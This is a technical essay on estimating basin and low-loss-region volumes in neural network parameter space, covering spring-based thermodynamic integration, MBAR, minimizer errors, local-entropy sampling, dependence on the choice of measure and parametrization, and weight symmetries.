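Random directions miss the rare long axes of a region, and the curvature at a minimum poorly predicts the region's shape further out. A random walk confined to the region can avoid both problems because it moves into the larger parts on its own and requires no assumption about their shape. Physicists developed volume estimates of this kind for packings of soft spheres, where they measure true basins of attraction.

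### Loosening a spring

The coordinates of N soft spheres packed into a box define a point in a space of 3N dimensions. Overlaps between spheres raise the energy, and steepest descent in the energy leads from almost any starting point to a stable packing. The energy corresponds to the loss, and a stable packing corresponds to a trained network. If the starting points are uniformly random, the probability of ending in a given packing is its basin's share of the total volume. *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* (2022) extends this idea to any system that settles into stable structures under well-defined dynamics.

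The method comes from Xu, Frenkel and Liu (2011), in *Direct determination of the size of basins of attraction of jammed solids*. They attach an imaginary spring between the walker and the minimum. Let B be the basin, u the distance from the minimum and k the stiffness of the spring, and define

Q(k) = ∫_B exp(−ku²/2) dx

With no spring (k = 0), every point in the basin counts equally and Q is the volume V. When the spring is very stiff, only points near the minimum contribute much to Q. The basin's walls then have little effect, and Q is close to a Gaussian integral whose exact value is known.

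Physicists call −ln Q a free energy. Its rate of change with k is half the walker's mean squared distance from the minimum, ½⟨u²⟩_k, which a simulation can measure. Adding up these changes from the stiffest spring to no spring gives

ln V = (n/2) ln(2π/k_max) + ln f + ½ ∫₀^k_max ⟨u²⟩_k dk

where n is the number of dimensions and f is the share of the stiffest Gaussian that lies inside the basin. This is thermodynamic integration.

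The function sin²(2x) from an earlier section has a basin of attraction around x = 0 that is π/2 ≈ 1.571 wide. With a spring constant of k = 4.39, 90% of the Gaussian lies inside the basin. The whole Gaussian integrates to 1.197, so the part inside contributes 1.077. As k falls to 0, the mean squared distance from x = 0 grows from 0.142 to 0.206, and half its integral over k is 0.377. The method therefore gives a width of 1.077 · e^0.377 ≈ 1.571, which matches the known width.

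In many dimensions, the procedure is:

1. Run an energy minimization from a random starting point to find a minimum.
2. Choose k_max so that about 90% of the Gaussian lies inside the basin. Draw points from the Gaussian and minimize the energy from each one to find the exact share f.
3. For each of a series of spring constants between 0 and k_max, start a random walk at the minimum. Propose a small random step, minimize the energy from the new point, and reject the step if the minimization ends at a different minimum.
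4. If the step stays in the basin, accept it with probability min(1, exp(−kΔ/2)), where Δ is the change in u².
5. Average u² for each spring constant and integrate.

A free walk eventually settles where nearly all of the volume lies. In the 10,000-dimensional ellipsoid used earlier, this is about 7.1 from the centre, whereas a random direction leaves the region at a radius of about 1.41. It takes many small steps to get there, and the estimate is wrong if the walk stops too early.

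### From 16 disks to 128 spheres

Xu, Frenkel and Liu tested the spring method on two-dimensional packings of 8 to 16 disks, which have few enough minima to find by brute force. They minimized the energy from up to 100 million random starting points and counted how often they reached each minimum. These frequencies closely matched the volumes from the spring method, even though the basins had complicated shapes. The test is convincing because the two calculations share only the minimizer.

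Their aim was to count packings. The basins fill the available space without overlapping, so the number of packings is the total volume divided by the average basin volume. But random starting points land in large basins more often than small ones, so the sample has to be corrected. The correction is difficult if most basins are too small to be sampled at all. In the larger of these systems, the basin volumes were close to log-normally distributed (their logarithms followed a bell curve). This distribution can be used to account for the small basins missing from the sample, provided that it also holds in the unsampled range.

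Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2015), in *Turning intractable counting into sampling*, extended the method to 24 to 128 spheres in three dimensions. Sliding the whole packing doesn't change its energy, so they fixed its centre of mass, which left up to 381 dimensions. They ran walks with different spring constants in parallel and occasionally swapped their positions, so that a walk stuck in one part of the basin could escape. They always accepted a swap that gave the walk with the stiffer spring the point closer to the minimum, and sometimes accepted one that gave it the point further away.

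They measured about 1,000 basins for each system size. Measuring each basin took 10 to 300 hours on a multicore computer, and the whole study took about ten million processor hours. They identify the full minimization at every step as the main obstacle to studying larger systems.

The study also found an unexpectedly close relation between a packing's pressure and its basin volume. The logarithm of the volume fell almost linearly as the logarithm of the pressure rose. Pressure is easy to compute, so the study used this relation to estimate how many packings there are at each pressure. A direct calculation was expected to take several orders of magnitude more computation than the one already done.

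### Linking the basin to a ball

A related method starts from a ball that fits inside the basin and whose volume is known exactly. If a random walk moving freely through the basin spent a thousandth of its time in the ball, the basin would be a thousand times as large as the ball. In high dimensions, however, the walk in practice never returns to the ball. Even in 93 dimensions, the largest ball that fits inside a cube takes up only about one part in 10^63 of the cube's volume.

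Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016), in *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*, bridged the gap with walks under different biases. Some springs pull the walker toward the minimum, and others push it outward. Neighbouring walks must visit many of the same places, so that their samples can be compared. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR) then combines all the samples. If walk j has a bias energy u_j(x) and supplies N_j samples, the integral Z_i of exp(−u_i) over the basin is estimated by

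Z_i = Σ_x exp(−u_i(x)) / Σ_j [N_j exp(−u_j(x)) / Z_j]

where the outer sum runs over the samples from all the walks. The unknown integrals appear on both sides, so a computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. This determines only their ratios. The ball sets the scale:

V = V_ball · Z_free / Z_ball

Z_free has no bias, and Z_ball counts only the samples inside the ball. MBAR also estimates its own statistical error and needs no numerical integration over spring constants. Its volumes agreed very well with those from thermodynamic integration. Both methods still require walks that explore the whole basin, so they could agree and both be wrong if the walks miss part of it.

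The 2016 study applied MBAR to packings of 32 spheres, which have 93 dimensions once the centre of mass is fixed. When the spheres were nearly equal in size and arranged in a crystal, the basins were roughly symmetrical around the minimum. In disordered packings, the basins were lopsided and the minimum lay away from the centre.

Every basin had a ball-shaped core, beyond which the fraction of points in the basin fell exponentially with distance. For disordered packings, most of the volume lay at distances where only about one point in 10^30 was inside the basin. Sampling random points on spheres around the minimum and counting those in the basin would therefore miss nearly all of the volume. The random-direction estimator for networks fails in the same way.

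Even a simple shape can have long arms like these. Martiniani and colleagues compared the basins with a 93-dimensional cube and found that the cube, measured from one of its corners, had a similar profile to the disordered basins. An earlier group had described basins as branched and threadlike away from the core, but at their method's resolution a cube would have looked much the same.

### The minimizer can create the basin's shape

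Each of these results depends on a minimizer that assigns points to the correct basin. Following the steepest-descent path accurately is slow, so most researchers used faster methods. Two popular ones are L-BFGS, which Yu and Morozov compared with SGD, and FIRE, which gives the descent some inertia. Both reach a minimum, but not necessarily the one at the end of the steepest-descent path.

Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, measured how often FIRE and L-BFGS assign points to the right basin. To find the right basin, they followed the path of steepest descent with CVODE, an accurate solver for differential equations, and tightened its error tolerance until the end points stopped changing. For packings of disks, the accuracy of FIRE and L-BFGS fell exponentially with the number of particles. Above about 64 disks,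 both methods almost never assigned a random point to the right basin. In a two-dimensional slice through the space for 128 disks, neither method assigned any pixel correctly.

The errors also made the basins look fractal. In slices near the density at which the disks just jam, the estimated fractal dimension of the boundaries was 1.40 with L-BFGS and 1.33 with FIRE, but only 1.10 with CVODE (a smooth curve has dimension 1). Maps made with the fast methods showed scattered specks where the accurate maps showed smooth, connected regions.

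Suryadevara and colleagues also measured the volumes of five basins at each system size from 16 to 128 disks, using 64 walks per basin. FIRE and L-BFGS consistently overestimated these volumes, and the error grew with the number of disks. FIRE's inertia probably carries it across ridges, so some points outside the basin are counted as inside it. All the basins together fill a fixed volume, so the estimates for other basins must be too small. The five measured basins were probably larger than average, because the study chose them by picking random starting points.

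This casts doubt on some of the earlier findings, and Suryadevara and colleagues name the 2016 study of basin shapes, on which Martiniani also worked, among them. The check on small packings is only partly reliable. With 8 disks, Xu and colleagues got very similar volumes from L-BFGS and steepest descent. But Suryadevara and colleagues found the fast methods relatively accurate only up to about ten dimensions, or six disks, and with 16 disks FIRE changed the shapes and sizes of the basins. Both calculations in the check used the same minimizer, so their agreement supports the random walk but does not show that the basins were the true ones. The 2015 study used a conjugate-gradient method that the 2024 paper did not test, so the size of its error is unknown. The CVODE measurements also show that most of a basin's volume lies far out in sparse arms, so that general finding still holds.

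For neural networks, the right minimizer for testing basin membership depends on the question. Finding where gradient flow ends up requires an accurate solver, while estimating how often Adam finds a solution requires testing membership with Adam at the same step size. The fractal edges that Liang and Montúfar proved for gradient descent with large steps are real features of that procedure, even if gradient flow on the same loss has smooth basins.

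Either way, the method requires a great deal of computation. A sphere-packing calculation takes about a million steps, each with its own minimization. If each minimization were a training run that took a minute, a million runs in sequence would take almost two years. At an hour each, they would take 114 years.

Ballard and colleagues suggest stopping a minimization as soon as its outcome is predictable. They trained small neural networks to predict which of four stable shapes a cluster of three atoms would reach. The predictions were good near the end of a minimization and worse earlier. Stopping early could save some computation, but wrong predictions would distort the volume estimate just as FIRE's errors did.

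### Local entropy around a trained network

Exploring a low-loss region takes much less computation than exploring a basin of attraction, because testing a point requires one evaluation of the loss instead of a training run. Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, use this advantage to measure local entropy, the logarithm of the volume of low-loss parameters at a given distance from a trained network. The idea comes from the physics of disordered magnets.

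They take all points at a distance r√n from the trained network, which form a thin spherical shell. Here n is the number of parameters, so r is the root-mean-square change per parameter. Leaving out the size of the shell itself, which is the same for every network with n parameters, the local entropy is

φ(r) = (1/n) ln ⟨exp(−βL(θ))⟩_r

The brackets denote an average over the whole shell, and L is the training loss plus a small penalty on large weights. In a network with 2,545 parameters, a difference of 0.01 in φ corresponds to a factor of about 10^11 in volume.

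The formula uses a gradual cutoff, set by β = 100, instead of a loss threshold. A point whose loss is 0.01 higher counts 37% as much, and one whose loss is 0.1 higher counts 0.005% as much. A network that guesses between two classes, with a loss of about 0.69, still has a weight of about 10^−30. In thousands of dimensions, such networks can easily be more than 10^30 times as common as networks that fit the data, and so dominate the average. Bae and Jeong's "effective solution volume" can therefore consist largely of networks that no longer fit the data.

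Random points on the shell would rarely hit the low-loss parts. Bae and Jeong therefore use adaptive sequential Monte Carlo, which introduces the loss in stages:

1. Draw 512 directions, called particles, from a distribution that slightly favours directions toward smaller weights. This distribution accounts exactly for the penalty in L.
2. Introduce a small part of the remaining loss. Each particle's importance is multiplied by exp(−Δt·βC), where C is the loss without the penalty and Δt is the size of the stage. The algorithm picks the largest Δt that doesn't leave too few particles with most of the importance.
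3. Record the average of this factor over the particles.
4. If the particles' importance has become too uneven, copy the important ones and drop the others.
5. Move each particle a short way along the shell, and accept or reject the move by a rule that favours low loss.
6. Repeat until the stages add up to t = 1. The product of the recorded averages estimates the shell average, apart from the known contribution of the penalty.

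Like the spring method, this replaces one infeasible comparison with many easy ones. Bae and Jeong run two independent groups of 512 particles at each distance and average the results. With their networks and settings, the starting distribution favors smaller weights so weakly that in about 2,500 dimensions it is practically uniform, unless the weights are very large. The sampler therefore has to find the low-loss directions mostly through its stages and moves.

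### A check against a solvable model

Bae and Jeong first tried the estimator on a perceptron, a classifier with a single layer of weights. Statistical physics predicts the perceptron's local entropy for random Gaussian inputs in the limit of infinitely many weights. They compared this prediction with estimates for 40, 80, 160 and 320 weights, averaging over ten datasets and ten reference solutions for each. The estimates approached the predicted curve as the number of weights increased. Estimates from the two groups of particles differed by only about 0.0002 nats per weight on average.

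The check is useful, but the perceptron is easier to sample than a real network. It had one training example for every ten weights, and its loss has no separate valleys. Bae and Jeong also used 32,768 particles per distance, 32 times as many as for their networks. Most of the predicted curve comes from parts that the estimator computes exactly. Over the distances tested, the known growth of the shell alone contributes about 2.7 nats per weight. Sampling is used only to estimate the classification loss, which contributes roughly 0.1. Agreement on the perceptron therefore doesn't guarantee that 1,024 particles reach every important region around a nonlinear network.

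### Mixed labels shrink the nearby volume

The main experiments test how the arrangement of the training labels affects the volume around a solution. Bae and Jeong measure label mixing by how often a training example's nearest neighbours have a different label, averaged over neighbourhoods of 1 to 22 examples. They divide this by the value expected for randomly mixed labels, so 0 means neighbours always share a label and 1 means the labels are as mixed as expected by chance.

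The experiment used 512 points in a square, half with each of two labels. Swapping labels between points produced arrangements that ranged from finely interwoven to large, separate patches, with 60 datasets at each of 18 settings. For each dataset, ten networks with 2,545 parameters were trained until each classified every training point correctly, and then the local entropy around them was estimated.

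More mixing made the local entropy fall faster close to the trained network. Further out, the curves for all the datasets had similar, gentle slopes, so most of the difference between them arose near the trained network. At r = 1, the networks that contributed to the estimate classified about 93% of the training points correctly when mixing was low, but only 59.8% in the most mixed datasets. Guessing scores 50%, so for those datasets the effective solution volume at that distance hardly measures solutions, and the results closer to the trained network are easier to interpret.

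The second experiment used networks with 2,461 parameters to classify MNIST digits, reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, as odd or even. Bae and Jeong flipped each training label with a probability of 0, 5, 15, 25 or 50% while keeping the images the same. With more label noise, the local entropy fell more sharply and at a shorter distance from the solution. At the highest noise levels, it rose again over a range of intermediate distances before falling further.

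This comparison isolates the effect of the labels better than comparing different image collections would. But all the networks fit their training labels perfectly, so those trained on noisy labels had to memorize exceptions, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of label mixing from that of memorization.

A third experiment compared 12 pairs of digits without changing any labels. The early fall was generally faster for easily confused pairs, such as 4 and 9, than for clearly different ones, such as 0 and 1, although several pairs in between overlapped or switched order. At r = 1, the contributing networks still had a training accuracy of 97.9% for 0 and 1 and 89.3% for 4 and 9, so the effect here can't be dismissed as a count of networks that guess.

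The shape of the curves is also relevant to the curvature methods. If the loss were exactly quadratic, its slope along any straight line from the minimum would be proportional to distance, so the ratio of slope to distance would be constant on each line. Flatter lines gain importance as the shell expands, so the average of this ratio over the contributing lines could only stay level or fall. In all three experiments, this average first rose. The loss must therefore steepen faster than the curvature at the solution implies, as the failure of the full-Hessian preconditioner already suggested for KL neighbourhoods.

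The trained networks weren't exact minima, but a leftover slope alone cannot explain the rise. Bae and Jeong tested this by moving equal distances in opposite directions and adding the two changes in loss, which cancels any slope at the starting point. For a quadratic loss, the sum divided by the squared distance would be constant. In their scaled units, this ratio rose by 0.42 with clean labels and by 3.51 with random ones, where the peak came at a shorter distance.

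They suggest that when labels are heavily mixed, the constraints from different training examples begin to raise the loss at nearly the same distance, which removes many low-loss directions at once. This is plausible, but they have not tested it directly.

### What a ground truth would require

A reliable sampler could be used to check how much of a region the estimators that need less compute miss, and whether they rank networks correctly, but only if both methods measured the same region. Bae and Jeong use the training loss with a gradual cutoff, so their results can't be used to check estimates for Scherlis and Belrose's KL neighbourhoods.

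The shell approach could be adapted. Let p(r) be the share of directions in which the star domain extends at least to r, now meaning the ordinary distance. The volume is then

V = n ω_n ∫₀^∞ p(r) r^(n−1) dr

where ω_n is the volume of the unit ball, as before. A sampler can estimate even a tiny p(r) by moving outward in stages. At each stage it keeps the directions that are still inside, copies them, and moves the copies around before going further. Testing a direction takes forward passes at points along the line, without any training.

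For the 10,000-dimensional ellipsoid, the directions that carry the volume make up about 10^−3,517 of all directions. If a tenth of the particles survive each stage, the sampler needs about 3,500 stages. An ellipsoid of the same proportions in a million dimensions would need about 350,000. Each stage also needs enough moves for the copied particles to spread out, which may add more to the computation than the number of stages does. Gradient-guided moves could help, though Bae and Jeong caution that such moves may carry particles only slowly between separate low-loss parts of a shell.

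If a region has infinite ordinary volume, a free random walk never settles into a fixed distribution. Weighting by the initialization measure fixes this. The weighting acts much like a weak spring that is never removed, except that it pulls toward the centre of the initialization distribution instead of toward the trained network.

It is harder to tell whether the sampler has missed part of the region. Two runs that start in the same place can agree because both missed the same long arm. Tests on ellipsoids of known volume would catch some failures. A stronger check would run the stages in reverse, starting from a point drawn at random from the whole region. With fixed stages and suitable moves, the reverse run gives an estimate that is very unlikely to be far too low, so it provides the upper bound that random directions lack. But the starting point must be a true random draw, which is available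 for artificial examples and perhaps for very small networks.

The first comparisons could use small networks. The digit classifier on which Scherlis and Belrose tested their preconditioners has 4,810 parameters, less than twice as many as Bae and Jeong's networks. For basins of attraction, Ballard and colleagues studied a network with only 28 parameters and 162 known minima. Researchers could repeat the disk-packing test on this network by training it from many random starts and comparing how often training reaches each minimum with the sampled volume of that minimum's basin.

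Success at this scale would not validate an estimate for a network with millions of parameters, because researchers would also need to know how the fast estimator's error changes with network size. In the packing study, the slope and intercept of the line relating log-pressure to log-volume both changed linearly with the number of spheres. If the error in networks followed a similarly regular pattern across several sizes and training methods, extrapolating it would be reasonable. Until such a pattern is found, a sampler can test the fast estimators only on networks small enough for the sampler to be checked.

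## How the measure and the coordinates change the answer

A volume depends on a measure, the rule that assigns a size to every part of parameter space. Lebesgue measure, the usual choice, treats every part equally, but which regions have equal volume depends on the coordinates. Many networks also have copies with different weights but the same outputs, and the regions around these copies differ enormously in volume.

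### Uniform in which coordinates?

Suppose a network has a single positive weight w. Region A contains the weights from 0.1 to 0.2, and region B contains those from 1 to 1.5, so B is five times as wide. A researcher could equally describe the network by t = ln w. In that coordinate, A is 0.69 wide and B is 0.41 wide, so A is larger, even though each network still computes the same function.

With n parameters, let ψ = φ(θ) be a smooth, reversible change of coordinates, and let J be the matrix of derivatives ∂ψ_i/∂θ_j. The volume of region A in the new coordinates is

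vol(φ(A)) = ∫_A |det J(θ)| dθ

If the determinant J is the same everywhere, every region's volume is multiplied by the same factor, so the ratios between volumes don't change. If J varies, the larger of two regions can become the smaller. In the example, J is 1/w, so regions where the weights are small are stretched the most.

Probabilities don't have this problem. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, give the standard rule for a probability density q:

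q_new(ψ) = q(θ) / |det J(θ)|

When a change of coordinates expands volume, the density falls by the same factor, so each region keeps the same probability. If w = e^t, a density that is uniform in w is proportional to e^t in t. Lebesgue measure therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, so it is not a neutral default.

### One function, two volumes

A ReLU network without biases that has 1,176 inputs, 64 hidden units and ten outputs has 75,264 weights in its first layer and 640 in its second. Doubling every weight in the first layer and halving every weight in the second leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, because a ReLU unit's output doubles when its input doubles, and the halved weights cancel this.

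This rescaling maps straight lines to straight lines and leaves the loss at each point unchanged. The star domain around the rescaled network is therefore an exact image of the original one, twice as wide in 75,264 directions and half as wide in 640. Its Lebesgue volume is larger by a factor of

2^75,264 / 2^640 = 2^74,624

or about 22,464 orders of magnitude. The scales don't have to be this lopsided to matter. Multiplying the first layer by 1.01 and dividing the second by 1.01 changes the volume by about 322 orders of magnitude.

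In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's n₁ weights by α and dividing the next layer's n₂ weights by α changes the volume by a factor of α^(n₁−n₂). *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) derives this factor while proving that the connected low-loss region around a minimum of such a network has infinite volume.

If both layers have the same number of weights, the factor is 1. This explains why Fan and colleagues found that rescaling doesn't affect the star domain's area in a network with one weight per layer. They suggested that basin volume might be more robust than other measures of flatness, but said it was unclear whether the result holds in higher dimensions. It holds only when the layers are the same size. In their main MNIST network, each of the 256 units in the first hidden layer has 784 incoming weights, a bias and 128 outgoing weights.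 Doubling all the incoming weights and biases and halving all the outgoing weights would increase the volume by about 50,631 orders of magnitude.

Dinh and colleagues objected to flatness measures in general. Rescaling divides the curvatures within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the second layer by α². Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian in such a network therefore has an equivalent copy that generalizes equally well but looks sharp, because its largest eigenvalue can be made arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, they show that many eigenvalues can grow at once.

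They also considered changing the coordinates of the whole parameter space. In a one-dimensional example with several similar minima, a suitable change made one minimum much flatter or sharper than the others. They concluded that a correlation between geometry and generalization is meaningless unless one specifies the parametrization.

These two arguments need different answers because rescaling moves the network to another point in the same space, while a change of coordinates relabels every point.

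### Measuring in units of the weights

A step of length 1 would ruin a network whose weights are around 0.1 but hardly affect one whose weights are around 100. Huang and colleagues give this as their reason for using filter normalization in their loss plots. Fan and colleagues also used it for most of their volume measurements. They moved from the trained weights θ₀ to

θ = θ₀ + c · (P ∘ F)

where P contains a random normal number for each parameter, ∘ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and c sets the distance. Each entry of F is the norm of the layer or convolutional filter to which the parameter belongs. Using the parameter's own size instead would cause trouble, because a weight of exactly zero would never move and its direction would appear infinitely wide.

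Measuring each parameter in units of F_i divides the volume by the product of those units:

V_normalized = V / (F₁F₂⋯F_n)

Filter normalization is therefore a change of measure, from Lebesgue measure to a uniform measure with density 1/(F₁F₂⋯F_n). In the ReLU example, rescaling doubles 75,264 of the units Fᵢ and halves 640, so their product grows by a factor of 2^74,624. V grows by the same factor, so the normalized volume stays the same.

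The drawback is that F comes from the trained network, so every network has its own measure. If two networks with a million parameters have regions of equal Lebesgue volume, but all the norms in one are 1% larger, that network's normalized volume is 4,321 orders of magnitude smaller. The volume hypothesis also requires a ratio of probabilities under a single distribution, which the ratio of two normalized volumes does not give.

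When Fan and colleagues repeated their MNIST measurements without filter normalization, the trends were similar but varied more between runs. The longest radius still shrank as a power of the number of training examples, but the exponent was about −0.09 instead of about −0.18. Between 60 and 60,000 examples, these exponents imply that the volume shrinks by about 61,000 orders of magnitude without normalization and 129,000 with it. The difference may arise because networks trained on more data have larger weights, which would make their normalized radii shorter.

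Huang and colleagues end their paper by asking what the correct definition of volume is in a space where rescaling doesn't matter.

### Transforming the metric too

Kristiadi and colleagues argue that changing coordinates causes inconsistencies only because researchers forget about the metric. A metric is a matrix G that defines the squared length of a small step δ as δᵀGδ. In ordinary coordinates G is the identity matrix, and most people leave it out. If they still leave it out after changing coordinates, they change which steps have length 1.

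Take the loss ½λw² with G = 1, and switch to the coordinate ψ = 2w. The curvature falls from λ to λ/4, and the region below any threshold becomes twice as wide. But the metric also becomes 1/4. The curvature divided by the metric is still λ, and multiplying the doubled width by √(1/4) gives the original width. In n dimensions, det(G⁻¹H) stays the same at a minimum, where H is the Hessian, and so does a volume calculated with the measure

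√(det G) dθ

This answers the part of the objection about coordinates. It doesn't determine which metric to start with, since any positive-definite matrix works. It also doesn't help with rescaling, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave to future work on symmetries. The two ReLU networks are points in the same space with the same identity metric, so their volumes still differ by 22,464 orders of magnitude.

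### A measure based on behaviour

The Fisher information matrix defines a metric based on the network's behavior. It is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability that the network assigns to an output. For a small step δ, the KL divergence between the old and new networks is about ½δᵀFδ, where F now stands for this matrix. The measure √(det F) dθ therefore gives more weight to places where the outputs change quickly. If this measure can be normalized to a total of 1, the result is the Jeffreys prior.

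Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the Fisher matrix is singular in overparameterized networks. Moving the parameters in some directions doesn't change the outputs, so the determinant is zero and every region has zero volume. Damping, which adds a small constant to the matrix's diagonal, avoids this, but the volume then no longer measures only changes in the network's behaviour.

The Fisher measure would be a poor choice for testing the volume hypothesis even without this problem. If the KL divergence is quadratic, the Lebesgue volume of the KL neighbourhood is

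V = ω_n (2ε)^(n/2) / √(det F)

where ω_n is the volume of the unit ball and ε is the threshold. Multiplying by √(det F) leaves ω_n (2ε)^(n/2), which is the same for every network. Scherlis and Belrose compare KL neighbourhoods to Tissot's ellipses, which mapmakers draw to show how much a map distorts each part of the globe. The volume hypothesis is about this kind of distortion in the map from parameters to functions, and the Fisher measure corrects it away.

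Recent work mostly uses the Fisher matrix to measure sharpness. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) define sharpness as the trace of F⁻¹H and prove that it doesn't depend on the parametrization. The proof needs an invertible Fisher matrix, and their experiments use only its diagonal, with damping, so the invariance is approximate. They also give the probability that SGD settles in a basin as proportional to √(det F / det H), but they acknowledge that their derivation yields only 1/√(det H) and that they inserted the Fisher matrix by algebra. Their theory therefore doesn't show that SGD is more likely to settle in regions that are large under the Fisher measure.

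*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, two other measures that layer-wise rescaling doesn't affect. Both can rank networks, but neither measures the volume of a region.

A more radical reply is to stop counting equivalent networks separately. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) groups parameter vectors that are joined by a smooth path along which the network's predictions on the chosen data stay the same, and treats each group as one point. All rescaled copies of a network then become the same point. The space of groups still needs a measure, and one natural choice is the probability that random starting weights fall into a given set of groups.

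### Weighting by the initialization

Scherlis and Belrose apply the same idea to ordinary parameter space. They weight volume by the Gaussian distribution used to draw the network's starting weights. The whole space then has a volume of 1, so no region can have infinite volume. For example, an infinitely long strip of width 2 through the centre of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ = 1 has a volume of 0.68. A region's volume is also the probability that one guess-and-check draw lands in it. Changing the coordinates doesn't change this volume, provided that the density is transformed to match.

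The Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−‖θ‖²/2σ²), so it is lower for larger weights. For a million weights with a root-mean-square size of 1.1σ, the density is about 45,600 orders of magnitude lower than for weights of size σ. A region around the larger weights would need a Lebesgue volume larger by the same factor to be equally probable, which it would have if it were about 11% wider in every direction.

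Scherlis and Belrose also express this trade-off as a description length. If the receiver of a message already knows the initialization distribution, the cost in nats of specifying a region A is

½ E[‖θ‖²]/σ² − ln λ(A) + (n/2) ln(2πσ²)

where λ(A) is the Lebesgue volume and E is the average over the region. (They allow each parameter its own σ.) Either a larger volume or smaller weights shorten the description.

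Rescaled copies still have different probabilities under the Gaussian measure. In the ReLU example, suppose the root-mean-square weight in each layer equals that layer's σ, and the region is small enough for the density to be nearly constant across it. Doubling the first layer and halving the second enlarges the Lebesgue volume by 22,464 orders of magnitude but lowers the density by 48,926 orders. The probability therefore falls by about 26,462 orders of magnitude, so the two measures rank the copies in opposite order.

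This correctly describes where random starting weights land, because they almost never look like the weights of the rescaled copy. But it covers only one copy, and the probability of drawing the function includes all of its copies.

### How wide the Gaussian should be

Training changes the size of the weights, so the initialization distribution may fit the trained network badly. *Hessian and Basin volume* asks whether the Gaussian should match the size of the weights at initialization or their expected final size, and what to do if they are largest in the middle of training.

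The width chosen for a Gaussian measure can greatly change how two regions compare. Suppose two networks with a million weights have small regions of equal Lebesgue volume, but their root-mean-square weights are σ and 1.5σ. The first network's region has the larger Gaussian measure, by about 271,000 orders of magnitude if the Gaussian has width σ and about 121,000 if it has width 1.5σ. If the networks had the same root-mean-square weight, the width would not affect the comparison.

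The Gaussian's width at initialization is the better choice for testing the volume hypothesis, because training starts from that distribution and not from a Gaussian matched to the final weights. But if the weights grow a lot during training, a comparison under the initialization measure may mostly reflect their size. Researchers should therefore report the weight norms and check whether the ranking changes with the Gaussian's width.

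A third option is to fit the width to the trained network. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, study a common way to do this, which chooses σ to maximize the approximate log evidence:

log p(data | θ) − ½ log det(C + I/σ²) − n log σ − ‖θ‖²/2σ²

Here C approximates the curvature of the loss summed over the training examples. The first term measures how well the network fits the data. The other terms combine a volume computed from this curvature with the Gaussian's penalty on large weights.

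Pal and Rai made 20 rescaled copies of one network trained on Fashion-MNIST. The copies all computed the same function, but their fitted width varied by a factor of about two and their log evidence varied by 34,700 nats, which is about 15,000 orders of magnitude in the evidence itself. Rescaling could also reverse a comparison between models. On CIFAR-10, a network with hidden layers of 64 units had higher evidence than one with hidden layers of 128. After strong random rescaling of the smaller network and mild rescaling of the larger one, the larger network had higher evidence in all 400 comparisons.

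Their remedy is to convert every network to a standard copy before applying the Gaussian. If s and t are the norms of a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights, the standard copy satisfies

s^(1−γ) = t^γ

for every unit. With γ = 0 all the incoming norms are 1, with γ = 1 all the outgoing norms are 1, and with γ = 0.5 the two norms are equal. The log evidence of the 20 copies then differed by less than 0.02 nats.

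The result still depends on γ. Across five values between 0 and 1, the evidence for the Fashion-MNIST network varied by more than 5,000 orders of magnitude. Pal and Rai choose the value that gives the highest evidence, which was 0.25 for this network and 0.5 for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In the original coordinates, their method also amounts to giving each trained network its own Gaussian. Like filter normalization, this makes the comparison consistent under rescaling, but there is no longer a single distribution from which one could draw all the networks.

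### One in 10^360,000,000

Scherlis and Belrose's figure for Pythia 31M is a probability under the initialization measure. Random starting weights have about a 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸) chance of landing in the trained model's KL neighbourhood. The estimate uses a threshold of 0.01 nats, averaged over 10,926 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Averaged over 31 million parameters, the figure is a less extreme 12 or so orders of magnitude per parameter, as if each had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of hitting its target. The total doesn't show whether the targets are narrow or lie far out in the tail of the Gaussian. If the trained weights were typically about seven times as large as the starting weights, the Gaussian's low density there could alone account for nearly all of the total.

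Even with the preconditioned estimator, the estimate is only a lower bound. It corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits, which is far from the shortest description of the model, since storing each parameter with 32 bits takes about one billion. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 nats would increase the probability by about 15 million orders of magnitude if the volume grows as the threshold to the power n/2, as it roughly did in the measurements.

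The figure also doesn't measure the chance of drawing a language model as good as Pythia, because the neighbourhood excludes models that predict text equally well but make different mistakes, and there may be a great many of these. It doesn't measure the chance that training produces Pythia either, because training moves the weights far from where they start.

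## Infinite and repeated volume from weight symmetries

The one-in-10^360,000,000 figure covers the neighbourhood of a single setting of Pythia 31M's weights. Many other settings compute exactly the same function. Some are separate copies far away in parameter space, and others lie on surfaces of constant loss that extend to infinity.

A weight symmetry is a transformation of a network's parameters that leaves its output unchanged for every input. The orbit of a parameter vector is the set of all points these transformations can turn it into. A continuous symmetry can change the weights by any amount, so its orbits are curves or surfaces, while a discrete symmetry produces separate copies.

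### Which networks have which symmetries

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the known symmetries. These are the main ones:

| Symmetry | Change to the weights | Where it is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by c > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by c | ReLU and leaky ReLU units |
| Scale | Multiply the weights that feed a normalization layer by c > 0 | Batch normalization and similar layers |
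| Shift | Add the same vector to the weights of every output | Softmax outputs |
| Change of basis | Multiply the query and key matrices by matrices that cancel | Attention, except with rotary position encodings |
| Permutation | Reorder the hidden units of a layer | Layers whose units share one activation function |
| Sign flip | Reverse the sign of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights | Tanh units |

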